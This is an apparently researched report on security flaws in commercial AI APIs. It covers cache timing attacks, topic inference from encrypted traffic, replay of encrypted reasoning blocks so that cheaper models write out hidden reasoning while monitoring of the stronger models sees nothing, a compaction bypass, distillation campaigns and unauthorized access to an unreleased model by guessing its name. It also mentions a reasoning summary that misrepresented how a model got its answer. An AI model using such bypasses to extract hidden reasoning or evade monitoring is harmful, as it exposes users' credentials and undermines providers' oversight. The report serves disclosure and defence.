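According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching cuts the delay before the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2025) gives figures of 85% and 90%. A customer with a private cache still gets these savings on its own repeated text, but loses them the first time it sends text that another customer has already sent. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening.

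The loss can be larger between users of one product, because they all send the same instructions. On most of OpenAI's recent models, storing a prompt's opening costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs 0.1 times that price. The table applies these rates to a product with ten users and gives costs as multiples of the normal price of processing the instructions once.

| Requests per user | No caching | One shared cache | A cache for each user |
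|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 11.15 | 21.5 |

If each user sends only one request, separate caches cost more than no caching, because every user pays to store text that nobody reuses. If each user sends ten requests, separate caches cost roughly twice as much as a shared cache, but still nearly four-fifths less than no caching. Separate caches also make each user wait longer for the first reply.

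### Why providers can't simply hide the hits

For providers that prefer to keep one shared cache, Gu and colleagues suggested hiding cache hits by delaying replies to cached prompts until they take as long as replies to uncached ones. Customers would no longer get faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time.

Sun and Xiao showed that an attacker can detect the time saved on one request from the timing of others. A server usually works through its queue without pausing, so when it skips some work on one request, it starts all the later ones sooner. The attacker sends a suspected text with other requests before and after it, each for a single token of output. If the text matches, the requests behind it finish early, even if the provider disguises the reply to the text itself. In one test, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 or 69 milliseconds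 sooner.

They tested this on their own server, with recorded Azure traffic standing in for other customers. With the server at up to half its capacity, one attempt was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The attack returned "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was there than when it wasn't. It became less reliable near full capacity, mainly because the server had already discarded the victim's text to free up memory. When several servers each kept their own cache, the attack's success depended on how the system distributed requests among them.

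To reduce the attacker's advantage from 98 points to 10 with random delays, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the match. They also proved more generally that customers can't benefit from each other's text without getting some information about it. A provider could still keep the savings from reuse for itself, for instance as lower energy use, but only with elaborate, resource-intensive control of timing. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of users that needs protection from the others. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a different defence but describes preventing reuse between customers as the most direct one.

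### Reading the topic from encrypted traffic

Separate caches don't protect users from someone who watches the network. Traffic between a user and a model API is encrypted, but an internet provider, a government or another person on a café's wireless network can still see the size and timing of every packet. The usual encryption adds a fixed amount of data to each message, so a longer message produces a longer packet. (The length of an encrypted reasoning block is a similar signal.) Many services also send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the sequence of packet sizes follows the lengths of the words in the answer.

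*Whisper Leak*, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an observer could use this to recognise a conversation's topic. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to 28 models from a range of providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

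For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, where guessing would score about 50%. All 17 scored above 98% according to the paper's text, but only 12 did according to its results table. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84% and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%. The Gemini models sent many tokens together, up to about 55 at a time, which may explain part of the difference.

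A real observer would see far more unrelated conversations than the experiment included. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, an observer could find up to 20% of those about money laundering with no false alarms for 17 models.

That projection is less reliable than it sounds. The published percentages match a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. Zero false alarms in a test that size can't establish a rate below one in 10,000. For four of the models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations, and one false alarm in 2,340 would produce exactly that drop. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution. The experiment shows that packets carry a strong signal about the topic, but it gives little idea of how many innocent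 people an observer would flag.

### Padding and its limits

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each part of a streamed reply, so that the packet's size no longer reveals the length of the word. Cloudflare, which runs its own AI services, had done the same in 2024 after an earlier study reconstructed some answers from the lengths of their tokens.

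The researchers measured padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, which was harder to protect than most of the models they tried:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or thought that padding probably made current attacks impractical. But considerable signal remains, because padding doesn't change the timing. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models, but it makes the text appear in bursts. Fake packets keep the text flowing smoothly but double or triple the traffic.

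Padding also doesn't hide how many tokens arrive together, which can depend on the text if the provider uses speculative decoding. With speculative decoding, a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. The server can send correctly guessed tokens together, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups than surprising ones. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an observer could use these groups to identify, with more than 50% accuracy, which of a set of known prompts a user had sent, even when padding made every token the same length. *Speedbumps* (2026) examines a different attack, in which someone slows the service down by choosing text that makes the guesses fail.

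A provider can prevent leaks from speculative decoding by turning it off, though responses will be slower. It has fewer options when the length of an answer reveals information. *Time Will Tell* (2024) used total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer, which can indicate, for example, the language of a translation. This works because nearly all current language models generate tokens one after another, so longer answers take more time.

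### What an attacker must already know

The insurer's program puts two pages of instructions before every claim letter. To find out whether a particular letter went through the system, an outsider must send the exact instructions followed by the exact letter to the same cache before the entry expires. An entry may last as little as five minutes under the default setting described in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, or up to 24 hours at OpenAI. Someone who can send that exact text already knows what the letter says, so they learn only that somebody sent it recently, not who sent it.

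Recovering an unknown prompt token by token would be much more serious, but Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice. They couldn't reliably detect the tiny drop in response time from one more correct token, and one wrong token ruins every guess after it. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and makes the next reply fast. An earlier attack did recover prompts in a simulation, but it needed more than 200 measurements per token and the ability to empty the cache between them.

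The leak is most useful for identifying the right text from a short list of possibilities. Sun and Xiao tested a program that answers questions by finding relevant passages in a collection of articles and adding them to the prompt. Their attacker knew when the victim had asked a question, and had to pick which of four passages the program had found first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. Knowing the passage gives a good idea of the question. The results are much less reliable with a longer list. If only one in 1,000 texts on the list is in the cache, Sun and Xiao's figures imply that as few as 14% of the positive results may be correct.

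The network observer in *Whisper Leak* doesn't need a copy of anyone's prompt and usually knows whose connection it is watching. But it needs access to the traffic, a topic chosen in advance and a classifier trained on thousands of conversations with the same model. The topic may also have to be fairly distinctive. The experiment's unrelated questions covered subjects such as rainbows and coding courses, so the results don't show whether a classifier could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion.

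An observer who suspects one person could also look for a pattern across many of that person's conversations. McDonald and Bar Or expected this to make identification more certain, but they tested only single questions.

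## Hidden reasoning that other models could read back (2026)

Customers of the large providers had the full text of the model's hidden reasoning on their own disks, in encrypted form. In July 2026 researchers found that they could read it without breaking the encryption. The providers' servers would decrypt a block for almost any customer who sent it in, and a cheap model could then be prompted to repeat the decrypted text.

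### Why providers hide the reasoning and then send it out

A reasoning trace is more useful for distillation than an answer, because it also shows how the larger model split up the problem, which approaches it dropped and where it corrected itself. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries for 10,000 prompts, trained a second model to guess the missing reasoning, and used the guesses to train a small open model. The small model solved 76.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. The real traces would probably help more than these reconstructions.

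Providers also hide reasoning for safety. They train models to leave harmful information out of their answers, but training them to leave it out of their reasoning too could make that reasoning less reliable for safety researchers, who use it to monitor what models are doing. A hidden trace can therefore contain information that the provider would not allow in an answer.

Providers still send the trace to the customer in encrypted form, because the model keeps no memory between requests and would otherwise have to redo its reasoning. Storing every trace on the provider's side takes space and complicates the service. It also conflicts with arrangements in which some customers pay the provider to retain nothing, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

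### What the encryption guaranteed

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which scrambles the text with a secret key and then uses the key to compute a short tag from the scrambled text. When a block comes back, the server computes the tag again. If even one character has changed, the tags differ and the server rejects the block.

Standard schemes of this kind also accept associated data, which they don't scramble but do include when computing the tag. A provider could put the customer's account number there. If somebody else sent the block, the server would use that person's account number, get a different tag and reject the block. The scheme ties a block to a person or a conversation only if its designers supply those details.

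By July 2026 no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme, so outsiders had to work it out by experiment. Green started experimenting after he noticed an error message about a "signature" in one of Claude's reasoning blocks. He found that the blocks grew when the model thought for longer, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected any block whose protected parts he had altered. As far as he could tell, the encryption itself was sound.

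Green could, however, send back an unaltered block out of order, in a different conversation, or from a different account, and the server raised no error. With OpenAI he could also send it to a different model, though Claude models were "fussy" about this. The tag proved that the provider had made the block and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the sender was the customer it was made for.

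Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning. That is the simplest explanation, but his tests can't exclude others. A server with a separate key for each customer would behave the same way if the block carried a label identifying its key and the server never checked which customer had sent the request. The fault would be the same in either case. Green pointed out that a single key has a further drawback, because the reasoning of customers who pay for zero data retention is encrypted with the same key as everyone else's.

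### Green's report and the answers he received

A server can accept a block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the decrypted text had reached the model. Usually he found none. But in one test a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number, and when he sent the block to a new session on another account, the same number appeared in the answer unprompted. This showed that the text could pass from one customer to another. He could not extract the text reliably. When he had told the first session to keep something secret, later sessions mostly kept it secret too.

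Green also found that the length of a reasoning block can leak a secret without any replay. If a model reasons for longer when the secret has one value than when it has another, an attacker can infer the value from the block's length or the response time, even if the answer never mentions it. Green extracted a one-byte secret from an application's instructions this way. Binding blocks to their owners would not prevent this, because the attacker is using the model's reasoning in their own conversation.

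Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programmes before he published on 29 May. According to him, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replays or side channels but might warn developers in its documentation. (Panfilov and colleagues later attributed Anthropic's answer to "the providers" in general, but Green attributes it only to Anthropic.) Green called Anthropic's decision fine, apart from its trust in application developers. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts, though he could not say exactly what harm this would prevent.

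Anthropic's answer was defensible given the evidence it had. Green had shown that another user's hidden reasoning block would work, but had no reliable way to read one. Panfilov and colleagues found one within about six weeks.

### A cheaper model as the reader

Their attack relies on weaker defences in a company's smaller models, which are built for speed and low cost. Providers train their most capable models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, and watch for customers who make such requests. In early July, Panfilov and colleagues took blocks produced by the stronger models and got weaker ones to write out the contents. Monitoring of the stronger models could not detect this because those models never received a suspicious request.

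They first had to know which models could use which blocks. The results differed between providers:

| Provider | Models tested | Whose blocks each model could use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model's, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5; GPT-5-mini; o4-mini | The GPT-5.6 models could use everyone's; each older model could use only its own |
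| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model's |

OpenAI's pattern seems to result from letting customers upgrade models. A customer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in the middle of a project could keep using the old reasoning, but GPT-5 could not use reasoning from GPT-5.6. This restriction gave little protection because Luna, the least capable GPT-5.6 model, could use reasoning blocks from Sol, the most capable.

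Fable 5 was the exception among Anthropic's models. It could use reasoning from the others, but none of them could use its reasoning, which shows that blocks did not have to be interchangeable. The table records only whether a model responded to a block's content, so the reason is unclear. Anthropic may have given Fable 5 a separate key or added a check on the model's name, or the other models may have ignored the block. The results also differ from Green's experience with Claude in May. Either Anthropic's system had changed by July, or the later group found a way to present the blocks that he had not tried.

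The researchers extracted reasoning most easily from Haiku 4.5, but with Luna they had to adapt their method to individual blocks. They estimated that decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each with Haiku would cost about $720 at Anthropic's normal prices. Generating the original reasoning would cost extra, unless the blocks came from logs that other people had published.

The paper also showed that decoded reasoning can contain harmful information that is missing from a safe-looking answer, and that an attacker can prepare a block that influences someone else's session.

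### How faithful the recovered text was

The weaker model writes out the trace as an ordinary answer, so it could omit, paraphrase or invent parts of it. The researchers had no original to compare it with, but they knew the original's length because providers charge for reasoning by the token and report the count.

Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site, and decoded the resulting blocks. They sent the recovered text back to the original model as ordinary input so the API would count its tokens the same way. They report that the median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three providers, and that between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of the original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary that customers normally see.

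A matching length shows that the weaker model wasn't giving short summaries, and the model is unlikely to have invented text of the right length for hundreds of different problems without seeing the trace. But a close paraphrase or a copy with a few wrong digits would also have about the right length. The check also assumes that the providers' token counts are exact. The paper therefore says that it cannot guarantee an exact match, but its authors' blog post says that readers can treat the recovered text as the original.

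Better evidence comes from the private data the researchers found in published logs. In real users' sessions, they counted 704 sensitive items in the decoded reasoning. Only 64 of these were entirely absent from the visible chat, so the other 640 must have appeared there at least in part. If the decoding model saw only the block, as the paper describes, it could hardly have guessed hundreds of details that matched a conversation it had never seen. This supports the accuracy of names, keys and addresses in particular. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning around them was decoded word for word.

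Some of the recovered traces also differed from their summaries in substance. For one mathematics competition problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning describes an orderly calculation with triangles. In the decoded trace, the model recognises the problem and states its answer before it starts to calculate. The summary would have misled a customer who relied on it to judge how the model reached its answer.

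### Secrets in published logs

Programmers and researchers often publish complete records of an AI agent's work so that others can check or continue it. Careful publishers first remove passwords and names from the visible text. Nobody outside the provider could do the same for the encrypted blocks, and most people probably did not know the blocks contained anything to remove.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data. They decoded the 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks in these records, then used another language model to search them for private information. It flagged 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%. Because a session can contain dozens of blocks, the share of sessions with at least one leak was higher: 328 of the 6,708, or 4.9%.

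The paper's headline figures are 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys. A third category brings the total to 912 distinct items. These counts cover all the sessions, including benchmark tests with fictional people. In one benchmark, ClawBench, the agent runs errands such as booking flights for an invented customer, Alex Green, who has a passport, a date of birth and a payment card. If Alex Green's passport number appears in the agent's reasoning, it counts as leaked personal data, though no real person is affected.

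The figure for genuine user sessions is the 704 mentioned above. The paper lists some of them by type:

| Found in genuine user sessions | Number |
|---|---|
| API keys | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| IP addresses | 6 |

The first four rows add up to 126, so if the paper counts all four types as credentials, more than two-thirds of the 182 came from real users. The benchmarks inflated the count of personal data more than the count of credentials. Credentials are the more immediate danger, because anyone who reads a working key can use it.

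Many of the leaks began when a user asked the agent to remove the secrets from a project before publication. The agent reread everything and, in its hidden reasoning, listed each value it had to remove. The user then published the cleaned project along with the encrypted reasoning, which still contained those values. This may explain some of the 64 items that were missing from the visible chats. Others may have come from the model's stored memory of earlier conversations. The decoding model may also have invented a few, which a comparison with the visible text could not reveal.

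People had chosen to make all these records public. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, since agents on people's own computers and in commercial services are more likely to handle sensitive information. Someone who stole such logs in July could also have read the reasoning in them. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them, and told the providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem before publishing on 10 August.

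### What the companies said and changed

Every provider acknowledged the report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers now validate blocks more strictly, for example by including session details in the tag, so that a block passes only in the conversation and for the model that produced it.

Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said the company was developing short-term measures against the behaviour described in the paper, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*. He added that the researchers had not recovered encryption keys, entered Anthropic's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. Google and OpenAI did not comment at the time.

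In a 30 September post, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw that let someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning replay it to recover the contents. It said it had also strengthened the separation between users, workspaces, organisations and model families, and added a check that holds back text that might expose reasoning as answers stream out. OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or entered a database of conversations.

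Both companies' assurances are consistent with the paper, which contains no claim that anyone recovered a key or entered a server. But they are less reassuring for people whose passwords are in published logs, because an attacker doesn't need the key to a block if the company that holds the key will decrypt the block on request. The personal data also did not have to come from Anthropic's systems, because Anthropic had already sent it to customers' computers.

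Panfilov told reporters that some traces could still be recovered, and that removing the risk completely would require redesigning how the APIs work. The risk remains because a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. A customer can always ask the right model, in the right conversation, to repeat that reasoning, and only the model's training and the provider's filters can prevent it from doing so. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden". They advise people to strip the encrypted blocks from any log before sharing it, and to treat secrets in logs already shared as compromised. OpenAI still had to extend its protections to copies of its models hosted by partners, and to add checks against attacks that involve tool output.

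### Tying a block to its owner

A small calculation shows how associated data makes a replay fail. Suppose the insurance company from the first section has account number 12, and is in conversation 7 with model 3. The model's reasoning, once scrambled, is the number 58. The provider's secret key consists of the four numbers 5, 11, 23 and 41. To make the tag, the server multiplies each item by its secret number, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97:

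5 × 58 + 11 × 12 + 23 × 7 + 41 × 3 = 706, which leaves a remainder of 27.

The block sent to the insurer contains 58 and the tag 27. When the block comes back, the server takes the account number from the API key and the conversation and model from the new request, then repeats the sum.

| Who sends the block | Account | Conversation | Model | Tag computed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer, with its next question | 12 | 7 | 3 | 27 | accepted |
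| A stranger who found it in a log | 31 | 7 | 3 | 42 | refused |
| The insurer, in a new conversation | 12 | 8 | 3 | 50 | refused |
| The insurer, after switching to a cheaper model | 12 | 7 | 2 | 83 | refused |

The stranger can claim to be in conversation 7, but needs the insurer's API key to claim to be account 12. Changing the tag to 42 would work, but the stranger can't calculate that tag without the secret numbers. (Real schemes use far larger numbers and more complicated functions, so that nobody can work out the secret key by collecting tags.) If the server left out the last three terms, as the providers in effect did, every row would give the same tag, 96, and the server would accept all four requests.

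The last two rows show what customers lose. The insurer might want to go back to an earlier point and try a different question, or finish a routine job on a cheaper model. Providers also reroute requests between models automatically. If the provider refuses the block, the program can continue from the visible conversation, but the model no longer has its earlier reasoning and may have to repeat it, which takes more time and tokens. Once providers tie blocks to accounts, researchers can no longer publish an agent's work for others to resume.

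In an appendix, Panfilov and colleagues propose a scheme that tries to keep most of these conveniences. They regard binding to the account as the simplest part, since it needs no storage and stops strangers completely. For conversations they propose a chain, in which the associated data of each block depends on the block before it:

aₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here τₙ is the reasoning in block n, aₙ₊₁ is the associated data for the next block, and ‖ joins items end to end. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the text does, and the salts are extra values mixed in. An attacker with a single block from the middle of a session could no longer use it, because the server would also require the block before it. When a program drops old messages to save space, the server would check only that the remaining blocks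 are in the right order. A customer could also split a conversation into branches, and each would inherit the chain up to that point.

The researchers deliberately left the model name out of the formula so that customers can switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. But this allows a version of the attack they had just demonstrated, in which a competitor holds a genuine conversation with a strong model, switches to a weak one in the same session, and asks for the reasoning. The researchers concede that someone who replays a whole conversation in order could still get a compatible model to write out the reasoning, and they rely on training to make the weaker models refuse. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest rejecting any block that comes from a different model, which would prevent this attack, but customers would lose the convenience of switching models mid-conversation.

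They also propose that a server never accept the same block twice. This would stop replays altogether, but the server would have to keep a record of every block it had received, which sending blocks to customers was meant to avoid. The rule is also hard to reconcile with programs that return earlier blocks with every new request.

None of this helps with blocks that are already public, because they carry no account number to check. Providers can protect those only by retiring the old keys and refusing everything encrypted under them. Businesses with paused projects would then lose the reasoning in their archives, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which a verified owner can have old blocks reissued in the new form. The server would still accept old blocks during that period, so strangers might be able to decode published ones unless another check stopped them. A shorter transition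 is therefore safer for people whose secrets have leaked but harder on customers with large archives.

A provider could avoid these compromises by storing the traces itself and giving the customer only a random reference number, but it would have to pay for the storage and find another arrangement for customers who want nothing retained. Alternatively, it could delete the reasoning after each turn, as several providers already allow, but the model would then have to start its reasoning afresh each time.

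### The route that the August repair missed

OpenAI's August repair covered reasoning blocks but did not cover compaction, a feature that could turn them into a different kind of item. Compaction is used when a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once. A model compresses the conversation into a shorter item, which the customer receives in encrypted form and sends back in place of the old messages.

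Xint, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, discovered in August that a compacted item could carry hidden reasoning past the new checks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The checks prevented one model's reasoning blocks from being sent to another model. But compaction ran on the same model that had done the reasoning, so the server accepted the block and returned a new encrypted item that older models would accept. Xint generated reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, had it compacted, and recovered it through GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It said this worked at every level of reasoning effort it tried.

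In the insurer's example, the tag on the original block was correct, but compaction opened the block and sealed its contents in a new one without the same restrictions. Any function that reads protected text and returns it in another form can create this gap. A provider that binds its reasoning blocks to a model has to find every such function and make it pass the restriction on. A test that only replays the original blocks will not reveal a function the provider missed.

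OpenAI confirmed the flaw, repaired it on 23 October and paid Xint a bounty of $6,000. It has not described the repair. Xint published its account on 26 October. OpenAI had already confirmed in its September post that outside researchers had reported related vulnerabilities in compaction. If Xint's report was among them, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the weakness about three weeks before repairing it.

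Xint argued that the flaw would have let a competitor distil OpenAI's best models on a large scale. It did not test this by training a model on what it had extracted.

### Whether competitors used hidden reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues had reasoning traces from Claude and GPT that almost nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI was supposed to see. They used the traces to look for signs that other companies had trained on similar material, and the results drew attention to Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

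One experiment used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general-knowledge test. For each question, the researchers started Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, which could be as short as "This is a known", and let Kimi write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. They then counted how many short word sequences from the beginning of Opus's visible answer also appeared in Kimi's. For comparison, they repeated the test with Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines.

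| Model | Questions | Overlap with Opus, no opening given | Overlap with Opus's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

The opening brought Kimi's answers closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, and the average effect was far too large to be chance. It had almost no such effect on Inkling. Other tests gave similar results. Passages of decoded Claude and GPT text were much more predictable to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, than to Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A few words of Claude's reasoning also shifted the style of Kimi's and GLM's reasoning towards Claude's.

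The paper states that this result cannot establish distillation. The questions were few, the decoded traces may contain errors, and the researchers did not control how the open models were served. When it was not given any of Claude's words, Kimi K3 resembled Opus slightly less than Inkling did, so the finding concerns how it reacts to a few of those words, and its ordinary style is not suspicious in itself. The scores are also based on the most similar answer from up to 100 attempts, so they reflect what the model can produce more than what it usually produces.

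The researchers checked whether Kimi K3 simply imitates any opening it receives. They gave it the beginning of Inkling's reasoning and found no significant shift towards Inkling's answers. This weakens the imitation explanation but may not rule it out, because Kimi's answers on science and mathematics already overlapped with Inkling's at 0.337 before any opening was given, which left less room for a rise. A more basic problem is that Claude's writing is widespread online, including in published logs, so a company can train on a good deal of it without setting out to copy anything. Deliberate training on Claude's visible answers might also produce some of these effects, and the experiment can't distinguish that from training on stolen reasoning.

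Anthropic and OpenAI based their accusations on their own records of who had used their services. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had already reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of this report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and also saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and had Claude turn it back into readable text in new sessions. If that is right, a competitor used the kind of replay that Anthropic had seen as having no security implications when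 Green reported it.

The same report accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distillation. By far the largest operation, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to WDEZ. Most of the dispute is about collecting answers on that scale, which doesn't require a flaw in the API. US agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies also recorded attempts to extract hidden reasoning, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

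OpenAI's post of 30 September describes a smaller campaign aimed at hidden reasoning. It began on 1 July at a low volume and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. One method was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another conversation to decrypt it. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but was not sure whether all the accounts belonged to one group. It described the requests as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

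In July, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The campaign that OpenAI later described does little to show whether Kimi K3 was distilled, because its busiest days fell in the last week of July, probably too late to have contributed to a model that Moonshot was already defending that month. Anthropic's February report describes earlier activity that could have come in time, but it describes only attempts and doesn't explain what Moonshot did with any reasoning it obtained.

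## How outsiders reached unreleased models (2025 and 2026)

The accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI linked to Moonshot queried models that any customer could pay to use. Unreleased models ought to be harder to reach, since a company can limit access to its staff and a short list of partners. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model restricted in this way, and a handful of people who weren't on the list reportedly started using it the same day.

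### A contractor's access and a guessed address

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so they could test and protect their own systems.

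Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the unauthorised use on 21 April. The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reprints long passages of the Bloomberg report, adds that the members use bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies have left publicly accessible.

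Bloomberg's anonymous source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The company that gave them this work had also given them permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group could therefore send requests with genuine permission, but it still had to find out where Mythos was.

The group guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for its other models. Details of that format had been revealed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several leading AI developers on training. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the intruders at Mercor got in through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. On the source's account, the group needed both the contractor's permission and a naming format that had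 leaked from somewhere else.

The access lasted at least two weeks, because the group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its report.

Nearly all of this account comes from one person. Bloomberg saw documents and, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), also received screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it gives little evidence of how they found it or what they had done with it since. The source said they wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. The source also said that, to avoid detection, they had sent Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity and had kept to tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic might be able to check this in its logs, but nobody outside the company can. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

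Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It added that it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. That neither confirms nor disputes the group's story. It is also only limited reassurance, because people can use a model without breaking into the company that made it if they have somewhere to send it prompts and get answers, which the vendor's environment apparently provided.

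An earlier leak at Anthropic, in March 2026, came from its web content management system. The leak exposed documents but did not let anyone use a model.

### Why knowing the name was enough

Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the group got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Fry was commenting as an outsider, and the "online location" in Bloomberg's report could also mean a web address. Either way, the group seems to have reached Mythos simply by sending a request with the right model name or to the right address.

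Suppose the insurance company from the first section guesses the name of an unreleased model, which the provider has opened to one outside tester. The provider's server could make up to three checks on each request:

| Request | Is the key genuine? | Does the model exist? | May this account use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer asks for a public model | yes | yes | yes |
| The insurer asks for the unreleased model | yes | yes | no |
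| The tester asks for the unreleased model | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief with the tester's key asks for the unreleased model | yes | yes | yes |

If the server skips the last check, it answers all four requests. Making all three checks blocks the insurer's guess but not the thief, so a provider must also limit the damage someone can do with a stolen key.

The Mythos group falls somewhere between the insurer and the thief. One member had permission to use some Anthropic models, but presumably not to share that access with friends from Discord. Perhaps nobody checked whether the permission covered Mythos, or perhaps it covered every model evaluators might need. The group also claimed to have reached other unreleased models, which would fit either explanation.

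A provider that doesn't check permissions is in effect using the model's name as a password, and names are easy to guess. A company's internal names might consist of a family name, a version number and a date. Once the company has announced the family name, an outsider who knows the format might have 20 plausible version numbers and 60 plausible dates to try, or 1,200 combinations. A program trying one a second would get through them in 20 minutes. By comparison, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible keys made of 32 random letters and digits. Names are also hard to keep secret, because staff and partners have to write them into their programs and test results.

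### Unreleased names in the Codex menu

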